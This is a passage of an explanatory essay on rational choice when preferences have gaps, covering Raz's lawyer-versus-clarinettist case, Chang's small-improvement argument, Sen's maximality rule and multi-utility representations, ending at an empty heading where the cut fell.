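# Rational choice when options are not fully ranked: maximality, satisficing and intransitivity

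## Options a person cannot fully rank

A theory of rational choice takes a person's preferences as given and works out which of the available options she may choose. Most such theories assume that, of any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz described a choice that seems to break this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives a version in which a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. The two do not seem equally good either, because if they were, a slightly better legal career, with a little more pay, ought to beat the musical one, and it does not seem to. The advice to choose the best option does not help her, because neither career is at least as good as the other.

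The basic relation is "at least as preferred as", and the others are defined in terms of it. A person *strictly prefers* A to B when A is at least as preferred as B but B is not at least as preferred as A. She is *indifferent* between them when each is at least as preferred as the other. She has a *preferential gap* between them when neither is at least as preferred as the other.

*Completeness* requires that, of any two options, at least one is at least as preferred as the other. A pair that fails this condition is a gap. *Transitivity* requires that if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C. *Acyclicity* is weaker and forbids only loops of strict preference, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Transitive preferences are always acyclic, but acyclic preferences may not be transitive. For example, someone who strictly prefers A to B and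 B to C, but has a gap between A and C, violates transitivity but not acyclicity. Preferences can also have gaps and still be transitive.

Preferences are a person's attitudes, whereas "better", "worse" and "equally good" describe the options. Philosophers make much the same arguments about both, and most of the literature on Raz's case concerns goodness. The term "preferential gap" is useful because it leaves open why the person has no preference.

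### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Ruth Chang gave this pattern of reasoning its name, the small-improvement argument. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets it out in five steps, which for Raz's careers run as follows:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. The legal career with a small raise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the raise is not better than the musical career.
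4. Therefore the legal career and the musical career are not equally good.
5. Therefore the legal career is not better than, worse than or equally as good as the musical career.

Each line is relative to what matters in the choice, here how good a career would be for this person. Chang calls this the "covering consideration". The claim that the careers are not equally good rests on a principle she calls the Substitutability of Equality: if two things are equally good in some respect, either can replace the other in any comparison in that respect. If the two careers were equally good, the musical career could replace the legal career without the raise in the claim that the raise makes law better. Law with the raise would then be better than music, contrary to what the person has already judged.

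A doubter may ask what justifies the judgment that neither career is better. Chang defends such judgments with an everyday case. A diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds that neither tastes better to her. Adding whipped cream makes the pie taste better than it did, but she still finds that neither dessert tastes better than the other. The diner is the authority on how things taste to her now, so it is hard to insist that she has overlooked the true ranking. Chang gives a more serious example of the same kind, in which a patient must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. Chang also cites experimental work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make this combination of judgments.

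Hardly anyone disputes that a raise improves a legal career, but a critic may suspect that the standard of comparison has changed. If money had no bearing on the original comparison, the raise's failure to make the legal career the better option proves little. Chang guards against this by holding the covering consideration fixed at every step.

The argument depends mostly on the judgment that the raise does not make law better than music. Perhaps the raise is too small for the person to notice when comparing two such different lives. Chang responds by making the improvement unmistakable, with two dollops of cream and some extra cinnamon. The argument does not require a small improvement, and *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines versions with a very large one, which seem a more promising route to the same conclusion.

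The pattern is older than Raz's example. The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954 as a way to tell indifference from preference by watching behaviour. R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa discussed another version in 1974.

A more basic objection is that the argument assumes transitivity. Stated in terms of preference, the principle about equality follows from transitivity. If the person were indifferent between law and music, and preferred law with the raise to law without it, she would have to prefer law with the raise to music. She does not, so she is not indifferent, and completeness fails. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh points out that one can assume completeness instead. A person who prefers neither law nor music must then be indifferent between them, and if she also prefers neither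 music nor law with the raise, she must be indifferent between those too. Since she still prefers law with the raise to law without it, her preferences are complete but intransitive. The three judgments show only that either completeness or transitivity fails, and Raleigh concludes that the argument cannot count against completeness unless there is some prior reason to keep transitivity.

He is right about the logic, but such a reason is available in a case like Raz's. The careers differ in two goods, and the person's values may not fix an exact rate of exchange between them. If those values permit a range of rates, the ranking has gaps wherever the permitted rates order the options differently, but it remains transitive. The numerical example at the end of this section works this way. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) treat the small-improvement argument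 as one of three related arguments, and derive the exact conditions of rationality under which each reveals incompleteness. They also deny that incompleteness need threaten rational choice, and suggest that, if anything, the threat arises when the underlying relation is complete.

### Four explanations of the gap

People who share the judgments about law and music still disagree about what explains them, and which explanation is right affects what the person should do.

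Raz accepted that the careers are *incomparable*. Chang's handbook chapter, *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, defines two items as incomparable when it is false that any positive relation of value holds between them. A positive relation describes how the items compare, not merely how they fail to. Raz thought that choice could still be rational. The person has good reason to take up law and good reason to take up music, and neither reason defeats the other, so either choice is justified.

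Chang disagrees, because she holds that a justified choice must rest on some fact about how the options compare. A person facing incomparable options can only "plump" for one, without the guidance of reasons, as Jean-Paul Sartre thought his pupil had to do when torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Raz held that a pear and a banana may be incomparable although wanting the pear makes it rational to choose the pear. Chang replies that if the want bears on the choice, it belonged in the comparison from the start and the pear was better all along; if it does not, bringing it in replaces the original choice with another. This argument counts against the view that a person can have *most* reason to choose one of two incomparable options, but not against the weaker view that she may choose either because neither is worse. Against the weaker view, Chang argues that "not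 worse" sometimes expresses a conclusion of practical reason and sometimes only the absence of one, and that the absence of a conclusion justifies nothing. The two sides disagree about whether a choice needs positive support from a comparison or whether it is enough that no alternative is better.

Chang's own explanation is *parity*. She rejects what she calls the trichotomy thesis, that one of two comparable things must be better than, worse than or equal to the other, and proposes a fourth relation. Two options are on a par when they are comparable, neither is better and they are not equally good. In *Hard Choices* she explains parity in terms of evaluative differences, which can have a size and can favour one side. If the difference favours one option, that option is better. If it has zero size, the options are equally good. If it has some size but favours neither, they are on a par, as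 with the tart pleasure of the sorbet and the warm comfort of the pie.

Chang argues that such options are comparable, using the example of Mozart's and Michelangelo's creativity. She imagines a sequence of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, running from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She holds that a small difference in a single dimension cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the sequence, including Michelangelo. Several philosophers have attacked this argument. Its form is suspect because equally small steps can lead to the conclusion that a man with a full head of hair is bald.

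The idea of a fourth relation has support beyond that argument. Derek Parfit and James Griffin proposed that options can be "roughly equal", and Parfit held that the imprecision would remain even for someone who knew all the facts. Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses parity through permissible attitudes: two options are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. His scheme allows 15 logically possible value relations. Carlson, in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, seeks to define parity using only "better than", which would make it less unusual than it sounds. If law and music are on a par, the person may choose either and still act on reasons, and Chang adds that the person can commit to one of them.

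John Broome, among others, thinks the case is one of *vagueness*. Just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald, it may be neither true nor false that law is the better career. The earlier (2007) version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* describes the construction he relies on. It compares a fixed musical career with a range of possible legal careers, ordered from poor to splendid. The musical career is better than the legal careers at the poor end and worse than those at the splendid end, and between them is a zone where neither music nor law is clearly better. If the zone contains more than one legal career, then either it is false throughout the zone that one career is better than the other, or it is neither true nor false throughout the zone.

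Broome rules out the first possibility with his "collapsing principle", which says that if it is false that the second of two things is better, and not false that the first is better, then the first is better. Suppose the zone were one of plain falsehood with a blurred upper edge. A legal career on that edge would be one for which it is false that music is better, and neither true nor false that law is better. The principle implies that law would then be better, so the edge would not be blurred after all. But "better" is vague and its edges are blurred, so Broome concludes that the whole zone must be one of vagueness.

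The principle is the weak point. Erik Carlson, Luke Elson and Johan Gustafsson have each offered counterexamples, and Chang argues that it is plausible only for things measured in units, as with weight, where the slightest difference settles which is heavier. A simpler argument for the vagueness view is that everyone already accepts vagueness and can do without an extra relation of value. The view also reveals a gap in the small-improvement argument, because a person who judges that neither career is better may only be recognizing that it is indeterminate which one is. On this view, it may also be indeterminate which career the person is justified in choosing. Chang objects that the person could then settle the matter by stipulation and the choice would no longer be hard, but Broome can reply that vagueness need not be slight or unimportant.

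The last explanation is *ignorance*. Donald Regan held that if any two items are described in enough detail, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value. If so, there is a true ranking of the careers and the person has not found it. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, argue for a related conclusion from language. They claim that, for every comparative expression, if two things are each at least as F as themselves, then one of them is at least as F as the other. When F is "good", this principle rules out incomparability and parity but allows vagueness and ignorance.

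One set of their arguments uses a further principle, that anything good is better than anything that is not good. If so, two careers cannot be incomparable when one is good and the other is not. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) answers this set of arguments, so the linguistic case against incomparability remains in dispute.

Chang's reply to the ignorance view starts with the diner, who lacks no information about her own tastes. For other choices, Chang appeals to practical certainty, which is enough confidence to act on given what is at stake. A commuter can be practically certain that she turned off the kitchen lights without knowing that she did. Chang thinks a person can likewise be practically certain that neither of two options is better and that they are not equal. The reply is strong for desserts but weaker for careers, whose merits depend on decades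 that nobody has lived through yet. Ignorance surely explains some of the difficulty of choosing a career, and where it explains all of the difficulty, the sensible response is to find out more before choosing. If the person can't find out more, she may lack the knowledge she needs to justify a choice.

### No common measure and no comparison

Writers use "incommensurable" in two senses. Raz used it for two options when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Chang reserves it for things that lack a common unit of measurement. The distinction matters because options without a common unit may still be comparable.

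Her use goes back to Greek mathematics. The side of a unit square has length 1 and its diagonal has length √2, and the Pythagoreans, who recognised only ratios of whole numbers, had no unit that measured both. They could still see that the diagonal is longer. Similarly, no unit measures both the moral worth of a gift to Oxfam and that of a new car, yet the gift may well be the morally better use of a bonus. Nor does any unit measure what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, but the achievement contributes more. Options can therefore be compared without a shared unit. Options that cannot be compared at all have no shared unit, because such a unit would be a way of comparing them.

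So the lack of a common unit for meaning and security does not establish a gap in the ranking of law and music, since one career might offer so much of both that it is better on any view. Showing a gap requires a separate argument, such as the one from small improvements. Reiff, in *Incommensurability and moral value*, dissents from the whole debate. He regards incommensurability as a presupposition rather than a theory about value, and thinks people are free to adopt it or not, depending on the conception of morality they want to embrace.

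A comparison can also fail because its standard does not apply to the things compared. The number four and the colour blue cannot be compared in tastiness, since neither can have a taste. Chang calls this noncomparability. It causes no trouble for choice, because nobody has to choose between options on grounds that do not apply to them.

### Five careers in numbers

The following example extends Raz's two careers to five, to check rules for choice against definite cases. It scores each career on two goods, the meaning the person would find in the work and the security it would give her. The careers are law (L), law with a small raise (L+), playing the clarinet (C), teaching music (M) and busking (B).

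An option's total depends on the weight *w* that meaning receives, with the rest going to security:

score = *w* × meaning + (1 − *w*) × security

Every weight on meaning from 0.4 to 0.6 is acceptable given the person's values. At a weight of 0.4, for instance, law scores 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.4. She strictly prefers one option to another if it scores higher at every acceptable weight, and is indifferent if the two score the same at every acceptable weight. Otherwise she has a preferential gap between them.

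| Option | Meaning | Security | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L: law | 4 | 8 | 6.40 | 5.60 |
| L+: law with a small raise | 4 | 8.5 | 6.70 | 5.80 |
| C: clarinet | 9 | 3 | 5.40 | 6.60 |
| M: music teaching | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.96 | 6.14 |
| B: busking | 9.5 | 0 | 3.80 | 5.70 |

The comparisons here require checking only the two end weights. The difference between two options' scores changes linearly with the weight, so an option that leads at both ends also leads everywhere between them. If a different option leads at each end, the ranking has a gap between the two options.

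L+ beats L at both ends of the range of weights, by 0.3 at 0.4 and by 0.2 at 0.6, so the person prefers L+ to L. L leads C by one point at 0.4 and trails it by one point at 0.6, which makes a gap. The raise does not close the gap, because L+ leads C by 1.3 at 0.4 and trails it by 0.8 at 0.6. The range of weights therefore yields the judgments used in the small-improvement argument. For L to beat C at 0.6, its security score would have to exceed 10.5, so if the scale stops at 10, no raise is large enough.

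Music teaching has a gap with each of the other three. It trails L and L+ at 0.4 and leads both at 0.6, while it leads C at 0.4 and trails it at 0.6. Busking loses to L+, C and music teaching at both 0.4 and 0.6. It barely has a gap with L, which is ahead by 2.6 at 0.4, while busking is ahead by 0.1 at 0.6. Two options can therefore have a gap without being nearly equal. Gaps are also not transitive, whereas indifference is when preferences are transitive. There is a gap between L and C and another between C and L+, yet the person prefers L+ to L.

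The numbers are illustrative, and those who deny that values share a common measure may reject them. Adding weighted scores assumes that meaning and security can be exchanged at some rate, even though the rate may vary. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, deny that such rates rest on a universal scale of value. They describe two candidates for a university post. One has an h-index (a citation-based measure) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, while the other has 40 and 7. They argue that if citations bear only on research and ratings only on teaching, the first candidate's 22-point lead in h-index neither outweighs nor fails to outweigh the 3-point deficit in teaching. The sharp limits at 0.4 and 0.6 are also an idealisation, since nobody's values have such exact boundaries.

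The range of weights is compatible with several explanations of the gap. If the gap is due to ignorance, a single weight in the range is correct and the person does not know which. If it is due to vagueness, each weight is one admissible way to make "better career" precise. On an account like Rabinowicz's, each weight yields a ranking that it is permissible to hold. Someone who holds a strict incomparability view can discard the scores and keep only the pattern of preferences and gaps among the five careers.

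## Maximality, or choosing what nothing else beats

None of the five careers is at least as preferred as all the others, so a person who may choose only the best option cannot choose any of them. A weaker rule lets her choose any career that no other available career beats. Its best-known defender is the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who worked out the formal theory in a 1997 paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. In a later public lecture, *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) disputes the belief that reasoning about a choice is unfinished until it finds a best option.

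Let *x R y* mean that x is at least as preferred as y, and *x P y* that the person strictly prefers x to y. For a menu S:

- x is *optimal* in S when x R y for every y in S;
- x is *maximal* in S when there is no y in S such that y P x.

The rule of *maximality* permits a person to choose any maximal option. Sen's own word for it is "maximization", which is confusing because many economists use that word for choosing the best. An optimal option is always maximal, since nothing can beat an option that is at least as preferred as everything else. A maximal option need not be optimal, because it may have a gap with one of its rivals. Here are both ideas applied to some menus of careers:

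| Menu | Optimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|
| L, L+ | L+ | L+ |
| L, C | none | L, C |
| L, L+, C | none | L+, C |
| L, B | none | L, B |
| L, C, B | none | L, C |
| all five | none | L+, C, M |

When all five careers are available, busking and law without the raise are each worse than some other career. No two of the remaining three are ranked against each other, so all three are maximal and none is optimal. Maximality therefore narrows the list from five to three but gives no guidance for choosing among those three.

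### When a maximal option exists

Every finite menu has a maximal option if and only if strict preference is acyclic. To see why acyclicity is sufficient, suppose some finite menu has no maximal option. Whichever option we start with, another on the menu beats it, another beats that one, and so on without end. Because the menu is finite, this sequence must return to an option that has already appeared, forming a cycle of strict preference, which acyclicity rules out.

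For the other direction, suppose that the person prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. On the menu of just these three, every option loses to another, so nothing is maximal. The same goes for a longer loop. A larger menu that contains the loop may still have a maximal option outside it, so the result concerns all menus, not any particular one. The result also requires the menus to be finite. If a menu contained legal careers with ever larger raises and no largest raise, each of those careers would lose to another, although strict preference would contain no loop.

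As Gray points out in *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of lecture notes on Sen's results, a maximal option can therefore exist without completeness or transitivity. Acyclicity is also enough for an optimal option to exist if preferences are complete, but a single unranked pair can leave a menu without one.

If preferences are transitive and a menu has an optimal option, its maximal and optimal options are the same. Let b be optimal and let x be maximal. Since b is optimal, b R x. Since x is maximal, b does not beat it, so x R b. For any other option y on the menu, b R y, and transitivity then gives x R y. So x is at least as preferred as everything on the menu, which makes it optimal. A person with transitive preferences therefore loses no guidance by adopting maximality in place of optimality, because maximality permits more options only when none is optimal.

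This result requires transitivity. In Gray's example, someone is indifferent between a and b and between b and c, but has a gap between a and c. Only b is optimal, yet all three are maximal.

Sen also showed that maximal choice can look like optimal choice from a different set of preferences. If indifference replaces every gap in a person's preferences, the options that were maximal become optimal. In the career example, this produces the complete but intransitive preferences that Raleigh described. Optimal choice cannot always be reproduced as maximal choice, because a pair may contain no optimal option but always contains at least one maximal option, whatever the person's preferences.

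### Sen's two cases

Buridan's ass stands between two haystacks, cannot decide which is better, and starves. People usually tell this as a story about indifference, but Sen thinks the ass then has no real problem, because both haystacks are optimal and it loses nothing by going to either. He prefers a version in which the ass cannot rank the haystacks. Each haystack is still clearly better than starving, so both are maximal, starving is not, and nothing is optimal. In 1997 he drew the moral that "only an ass will wait for optimization". Jitendranath (2024) quotes the passage in full in *Optimization and Beyond* before attacking it.

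The lecture uses the story to illustrate what Sen calls *tentative* incompleteness. One haystack is very likely larger or more luscious than the other, and with more time or information the ass might find out which. Sen accepts that people should look for such information when they can. But when they must choose while the ranking still has a gap, advising them to find out more doesn't answer the question of what to do now.

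Incompleteness can also be *assertive*, meaning that the person has finished reasoning and concluded that neither option is at least as good as the other. Sen imagines Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism in West Asia, who can prevent only one of two attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other, and Sen thinks he could then reasonably choose either. Ashraf can still rank many other outcomes, and would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria, for instance. He would therefore have good reason to avoid worse outcomes if they were also among his options.

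Sen's larger interest is in justice, where he thinks incomplete rankings already settle many urgent questions. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both argued for the abolition of slavery. They would probably have disagreed about the ideal society to follow it, with Smith leaving more room for markets, but they could agree that abolition would be an improvement without settling that disagreement. The example supports the claim that a partial ranking can be useful, but it offers less support for choosing one maximal option over another, a choice Sen concedes reasoning alone cannot guide.

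### Consistency across menus

Economists often test a rule by checking how its permissions change as the menu grows or shrinks. Write c(S) for the set of options that a rule permits from menu S. Three of the standard conditions, which Sen made well known, are as follows:

- *Alpha* (contraction): an option that is permissible on a large menu is still permissible on any smaller menu that contains it. If x ∈ c(T) and x ∈ S ⊆ T, then x ∈ c(S).
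- *Gamma* (expansion): an option that is permissible on each of two menus is permissible on the menu that combines them. c(S) ∩ c(T) ⊆ c(S ∪ T).
- *Beta*: if two options are both permissible on a menu, then on any larger menu they are either both permissible or both impermissible. If x, y ∈ c(S) and S ⊆ T, then x ∈ c(T) if and only if y ∈ c(T).

Maximality satisfies alpha, because if nothing on a menu beats x, nothing on a smaller part of that menu does. It also satisfies gamma, because if x is unbeaten on each of two menus, nothing on the combined menu beats it, since every option there comes from one of the two. In Jitendranath's example of gamma, someone who is among a university's best teachers of classical logic and among its best teachers of non-classical logic is also one of its best logic teachers.

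Maximality violates beta. If the only options are law and the clarinet, the person may choose either. Adding law with the raise rules out the original legal career, but the person may still choose the clarinet. Similarly, the person may choose either law or busking when those are the only options, but adding the clarinet rules out busking and not law.

We should expect these failures when preferences have gaps. When preferences are complete and transitive, two options can both be optimal only if the person is indifferent between them, and anything that beats one must then beat the other. But if there is a gap between two options, an improved version of one can beat the original without beating the other, as in the small-improvement argument. Requiring every rational person to satisfy beta would therefore rule out maximality for transitive preferences with gaps of this kind, and that requirement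 would need its own argument.

### What choices reveal about preferences

The failure of beta matters to anyone who tries to infer preferences from behaviour. Economists commonly rely on the weak axiom of revealed preference. In the version that Gray uses, if x and y are both on a menu and a person's choices include x but not y, then she strictly prefers x to y. This inference identifies an underlying preference relation exactly when her choices satisfy both alpha and beta.

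Now suppose an economist knows which careers the person is willing to choose from each menu. When the menu is law, law with the raise, and the clarinet, she is willing to choose the clarinet but not law without the raise. The economist wrongly concludes that she strictly prefers the clarinet to law. She rejects law from the larger menu only because law with the raise is better, and when the menu contains only law and the clarinet, she is willing to choose either. Gray describes the same structure with saving a human life, winning a sum of money, and winning a larger sum. Someone who finds the life and the money incommensurable reveals no preference between them by choosing one.

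The economist could do better by looking only at pairs. If the person is willing to choose L+ but not L when those are the only two options, she strictly prefers L+. Given alpha and gamma, she may choose an option from a finite menu exactly when she may choose it from every pair it forms with another option on the menu. But the economist would need to know every option she may choose from each pair, and people usually reveal only the one they take. Seeing her become a clarinettist shows at most that she considered nothing else on the menu better.

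Her choices from pairs also cannot show whether she is indifferent between two options or has a gap in her ranking, since she may choose either option in both cases. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, weaken the standard axiom and argue that an observer may then be able to tell indifference from a gap by her choices. *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, however, finds that one-shot choices cannot distinguish them, and uses sequences of trades instead.

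In the career example, an observer who assumes that the person's preferences are transitive can take the beta failure as evidence of a gap between law and the clarinet. Without that assumption, the choices fit complete but intransitive preferences equally well, by Sen's result on replacing gaps with indifference.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) fitted three general models of choice to subjects' behaviour. Nearly 60% of the subjects were well explained by one of the models, and models in which people maximise incomplete preferences best explained 22% of all subjects. These subjects typically showed the differences between indifference and indecision that such models allow. The result doesn't show whether people choose rationally, but it is a reason not to assume completeness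 in a method for learning preferences.

A gap in a person's preferences cannot explain every odd choice. Gray describes a party guest who asks for one of two mangos, then switches to an apple when somebody takes the other mango, presumably because he does not want to take the last one. His choices violate alpha, which maximality always satisfies when preferences stay fixed, so a gap cannot explain them. Sen's explanation for such cases is that people care about social norms and how they come to have something, as well as what they end up with.

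### Does maximality permit too much?

The choice between law and busking illustrates the complaint. Busking outscores law only at acceptable weights above about 0.59, a small part of the range, yet maximality permits the person to choose busking when law is the only alternative. It also permits choosing music teaching from the full list, although it does not have the highest score at any acceptable weight. The more gaps a ranking has, the more options the rule permits. If there were a gap between every pair of careers, the person could choose any of them.

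The complaint describes the rule accurately, but the permissiveness may not be a mistake. Maximality uses only the pattern of preferences and gaps, which does not include how lopsided each gap is. Someone who rejects the numerical scores, as a strict believer in incomparability would, has no other information for narrowing the rule, but anyone who accepts the scores should probably use them. Isaac Levi's rule, for instance, permits only options that are best on at least one acceptable weighting, and so excludes music teaching. The objection therefore supports supplementing maximality where the extra information exists, but it is a poor argument for readmitting options that maximality excludes.

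The worry also arises for repeated choices. The person could give up law with the raise for the clarinet, and then give up the clarinet for law without the raise. Maximality permits each exchange on its own, yet she ends up with something worse than she had at the start. Trades between options she is indifferent between could not leave her worse off in this way, according to *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*. Sequences of trades that do leave her worse off are the basis of the money-pump argument, which needs separate treatment because it depends on how much the person remembers and foresees. The argument does not show that any maximal option is wrong to choose in a single choice from a fixed menu.

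### Grave choices and trivial ties

Maximality may seem unable to account for what makes a dilemma terrible if it permits either option, just as it permits a shopper to take either of two identical tins of soup. Jitendranath makes this objection using the case of Sophie, a prisoner in a Nazi concentration camp. A guard tells her that one of her two children will live and that she must choose which. The two outcomes seem unranked, so both are maximal, and maximality implies that she can make a rationally justified choice. Jitendranath defines a *hard choice* as a situation in which no choice is rationally justified. Maximality would therefore imply that Sophie's choice is not hard, which he considers absurd.

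Much here depends on the definition. Everyone agrees that Sophie's choice is hard in the ordinary sense, because whatever she does, she loses a child and may never forgive herself. It doesn't follow that saving either child would be irrational or unjustified. Sen's treatment of Ashraf suggests the same reply. Ashraf's position "may not be comfortable", Sen writes, but he has violated no requirement of reason whichever attack he prevents. Calling an option permissible doesn't imply that the choice is unimportant or that the person should feel no regret.

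The reply is stronger if Sophie can also refuse to choose, in which case both children die. Saving either child is better than refusing, so maximality rules out refusing. If no choice were justified without a best option, it would be hard to explain why refusing is less justified than saving one child. A critic could answer that Sophie has a decisive reason not to refuse but still has no justified choice between the children. This critic agrees with maximality about what she must not do, and disagrees only about whether to call the remaining options "justified".

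Maximality also treats a gap differently from a tie. If law and the clarinet were tied, a raise for the lawyer would make the clarinet impermissible. Because there is a gap between them instead, the clarinet remains permissible. Maximality permits the same choices in both cases only before the raise, and even then the person need not decide in the same way. She may toss a coin between two tied soups and spend months deliberating about a career.

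### Does a justified choice need a best option?

The other objections rest on a general view about justification, which Hsieh (2007), in *Maximization, Incomparability, and Managerial Choice*, describes as the view that a choice is justified only if the chosen option is at least as good as the alternatives. Michael Jensen used this view to argue that managers should pursue only the long-run market value of their firms. Stakeholder theory gives weight to the interests of workers, customers and others, and he argued against it because it provides no single measure for ranking the alternatives. Hsieh argues against Jensen's account.

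Sen replies that the demand for an option at least as good as the rest assumes what is in dispute. If two options are unranked, anyone who insists that one must be at least as good as the other needs a reason. A complete ranking would make decisions easier, but that is not evidence that the ranking is complete.

Chang's objection that "not worse" may express only the absence of a conclusion is harder to dismiss, but Sen's distinction between tentative and assertive incompleteness helps answer it. When incompleteness is assertive, every comparison has an answer. It is false that preventing the attack on Nineveh is at least as good as preventing the killings, and false that preventing the killings is at least as good as preventing the attack. Ashraf has reached a conclusion about both options, and he has positive reasons for each. Chang's objection has more force when incompleteness is tentative,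 because further thought might show that one option is worse.

On Broome's vagueness view, if it is neither true nor false that law is better than the clarinet, it is also neither true nor false that the clarinet is maximal when the two are compared. A defender of maximality would therefore have to restate the rule, perhaps to permit any option that is not definitely worse than any other. This version permits the same choices in the career example if each acceptable weight is one way of making "better" precise. But it lets a person choose an option when it is neither true nor false that the option is the worse one, so its justification is weaker than Ashraf's.

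Jitendranath also has a formal argument against maximality. It assumes that hard choices exist and relies on a principle he calls Existence of Reasons for Choice. The principle applies when a new option y is added to a menu from which a person can make a justified choice. If she can also make a justified choice between y and each option she could justifiably choose from the original menu, then she can make a justified choice from the expanded menu. His example is a doctor who has diagnosed tuberculosis when a nurse asks whether the patient might have COVID-19 instead. If the doctor can decide between those two diagnoses, she can still make a justified diagnosis after hearing the nurse's suggestion.

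The argument builds up a menu one option at a time. A menu with a single option has a maximal option, so by maximality there is a justified choice. The argument then adds another option, which forms a pair with any option the person could justifiably have chosen before. Every pair has a maximal option, so by maximality there is a justified choice from this pair, and the principle extends this to the enlarged menu. Repeating the step covers every finite menu, so no hard choices exist, contrary to the assumption. Jitendranath concludes that we must reject maximality.

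The proof is valid, but the principle is stronger than the medical example suggests. The person who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X can justifiably choose X from X and Y, and Z from X and Z. The principle then implies that she has a justified choice from all three, although each loses to another. Jitendranath welcomes this result because he holds that looping preferences do not make a choice hard. A defender of maximality can instead reject the principle and say that hard choices exist and arise from loops, where nothing is maximal. On finite menus without loops, maximality yields a justified choice without the principle, so the dispute about those menus is again about whether Sophie and Ashraf can choose with justification.

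Jitendranath suggests that once Sen's donkey takes into account that it will starve if it doesn't choose, it has a reason to rank the two haystacks as equally good, which makes both optimal. This seems wrong, because the prospect of starvation makes each haystack better than nothing but doesn't affect how they compare with each other. If the haystacks had become equally good, adding a handful of hay to one would have to make it the better one. But a hungry donkey that could not rank the haystacks before might still be unable to rank them after the handful was added.

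He adds that when more information could close a gap, we should keep inquiring rather than treat the options as equal. He imagines a doctor treating COVID-19 patients when there is no known cure, who cannot rank prescribing a drug cocktail that includes chloroquine against withholding it. The evidence of benefit is inconclusive, and some studies report fatal heart problems. Further research is clearly worthwhile, but while it goes on, the doctor still has to decide whether to give each patient the drugs. Maximality permits either choice without requiring the doctor to pretend that they are equally good. Jitendranath may have softened his view since. In their 2025 paper on small amendment arguments, he, van Hees and Luttens deny that incompleteness necessarily threatens rational choice, which seems hard to reconcile with the claim that a gap at the top of the ranking leaves a person with no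 justified choice.

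## Rules that use every acceptable weighting of the goods

Maximality does not use the scores behind the person's preferences and gaps, and it leaves her with three careers: law with the raise, the clarinet and music teaching. If the gaps arise because her values permit several ways of weighing meaning against security, a rule can also use what each weighting implies.

### One ranking, many utility functions

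A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. One function cannot represent a gap, because of any two numbers either one is higher or they are equal. A set of functions can. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, define the idea as follows. A set U represents a person's preferences when, for all options x and y,

x R y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in U.

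If some functions in the set favour x and others favour y, the person has a gap between them.

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He still used a single function, which gives a higher number to whichever of two options the person strictly prefers and equal numbers to options she is indifferent between. The scores at a weight of 0.5 are a function of this kind for the five careers. Law with the raise scores highest, at 6.25, and is therefore maximal, as any option that comes first under such a function must be. But the scores also rank it above the clarinet, at 6.0, although the person has a gap between the two. As Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, a single function can be used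 to find one maximal option but not to recover all of them.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that a set of functions can represent incomplete preferences over lotteries exactly, with each function valuing a lottery at its expected utility. They assumed that the possible prizes form a compact metric space, as any finite list of prizes does, and kept the standard axioms of expected utility theory other than completeness. Preferences must be transitive, must not reverse suddenly in the limit of a sequence of lotteries (continuity), and must not change when two lotteries are each mixed with a third in the same proportions (independence). Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, dropped the lotteries and asked when a set of continuous or nearly continuous functions can represent a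 ranking of the options themselves. They found the requirements surprisingly weak, unless the set has to be finite.

Two versions of the idea treat ties differently. In Dubra and his co-authors' version, a person strictly prefers x to y when no function favours y and at least one favours x. In Evren's version, every function must favour x. The career example follows Evren's version, but both versions give the same preferences there because no two careers tie at either end of the range of weights.

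Gorno and Rivello give an example where the versions differ. Ann values bundles of two goods by two functions, q₁ + q₂ and q₁ + 2q₂. Each good costs 1, and she has 1 to spend. One unit of the first good scores 1 on both functions, while one unit of the second scores 1 on q₁ + q₂ and 2 on q₁ + 2q₂. On the first version, Ann strictly prefers the second good. But the first good ties for best on q₁ + q₂, so a rule that permits whatever is best on some function would let her choose the worse good. Evren's version avoids this by leaving the two goods unranked.

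### Permissible orderings

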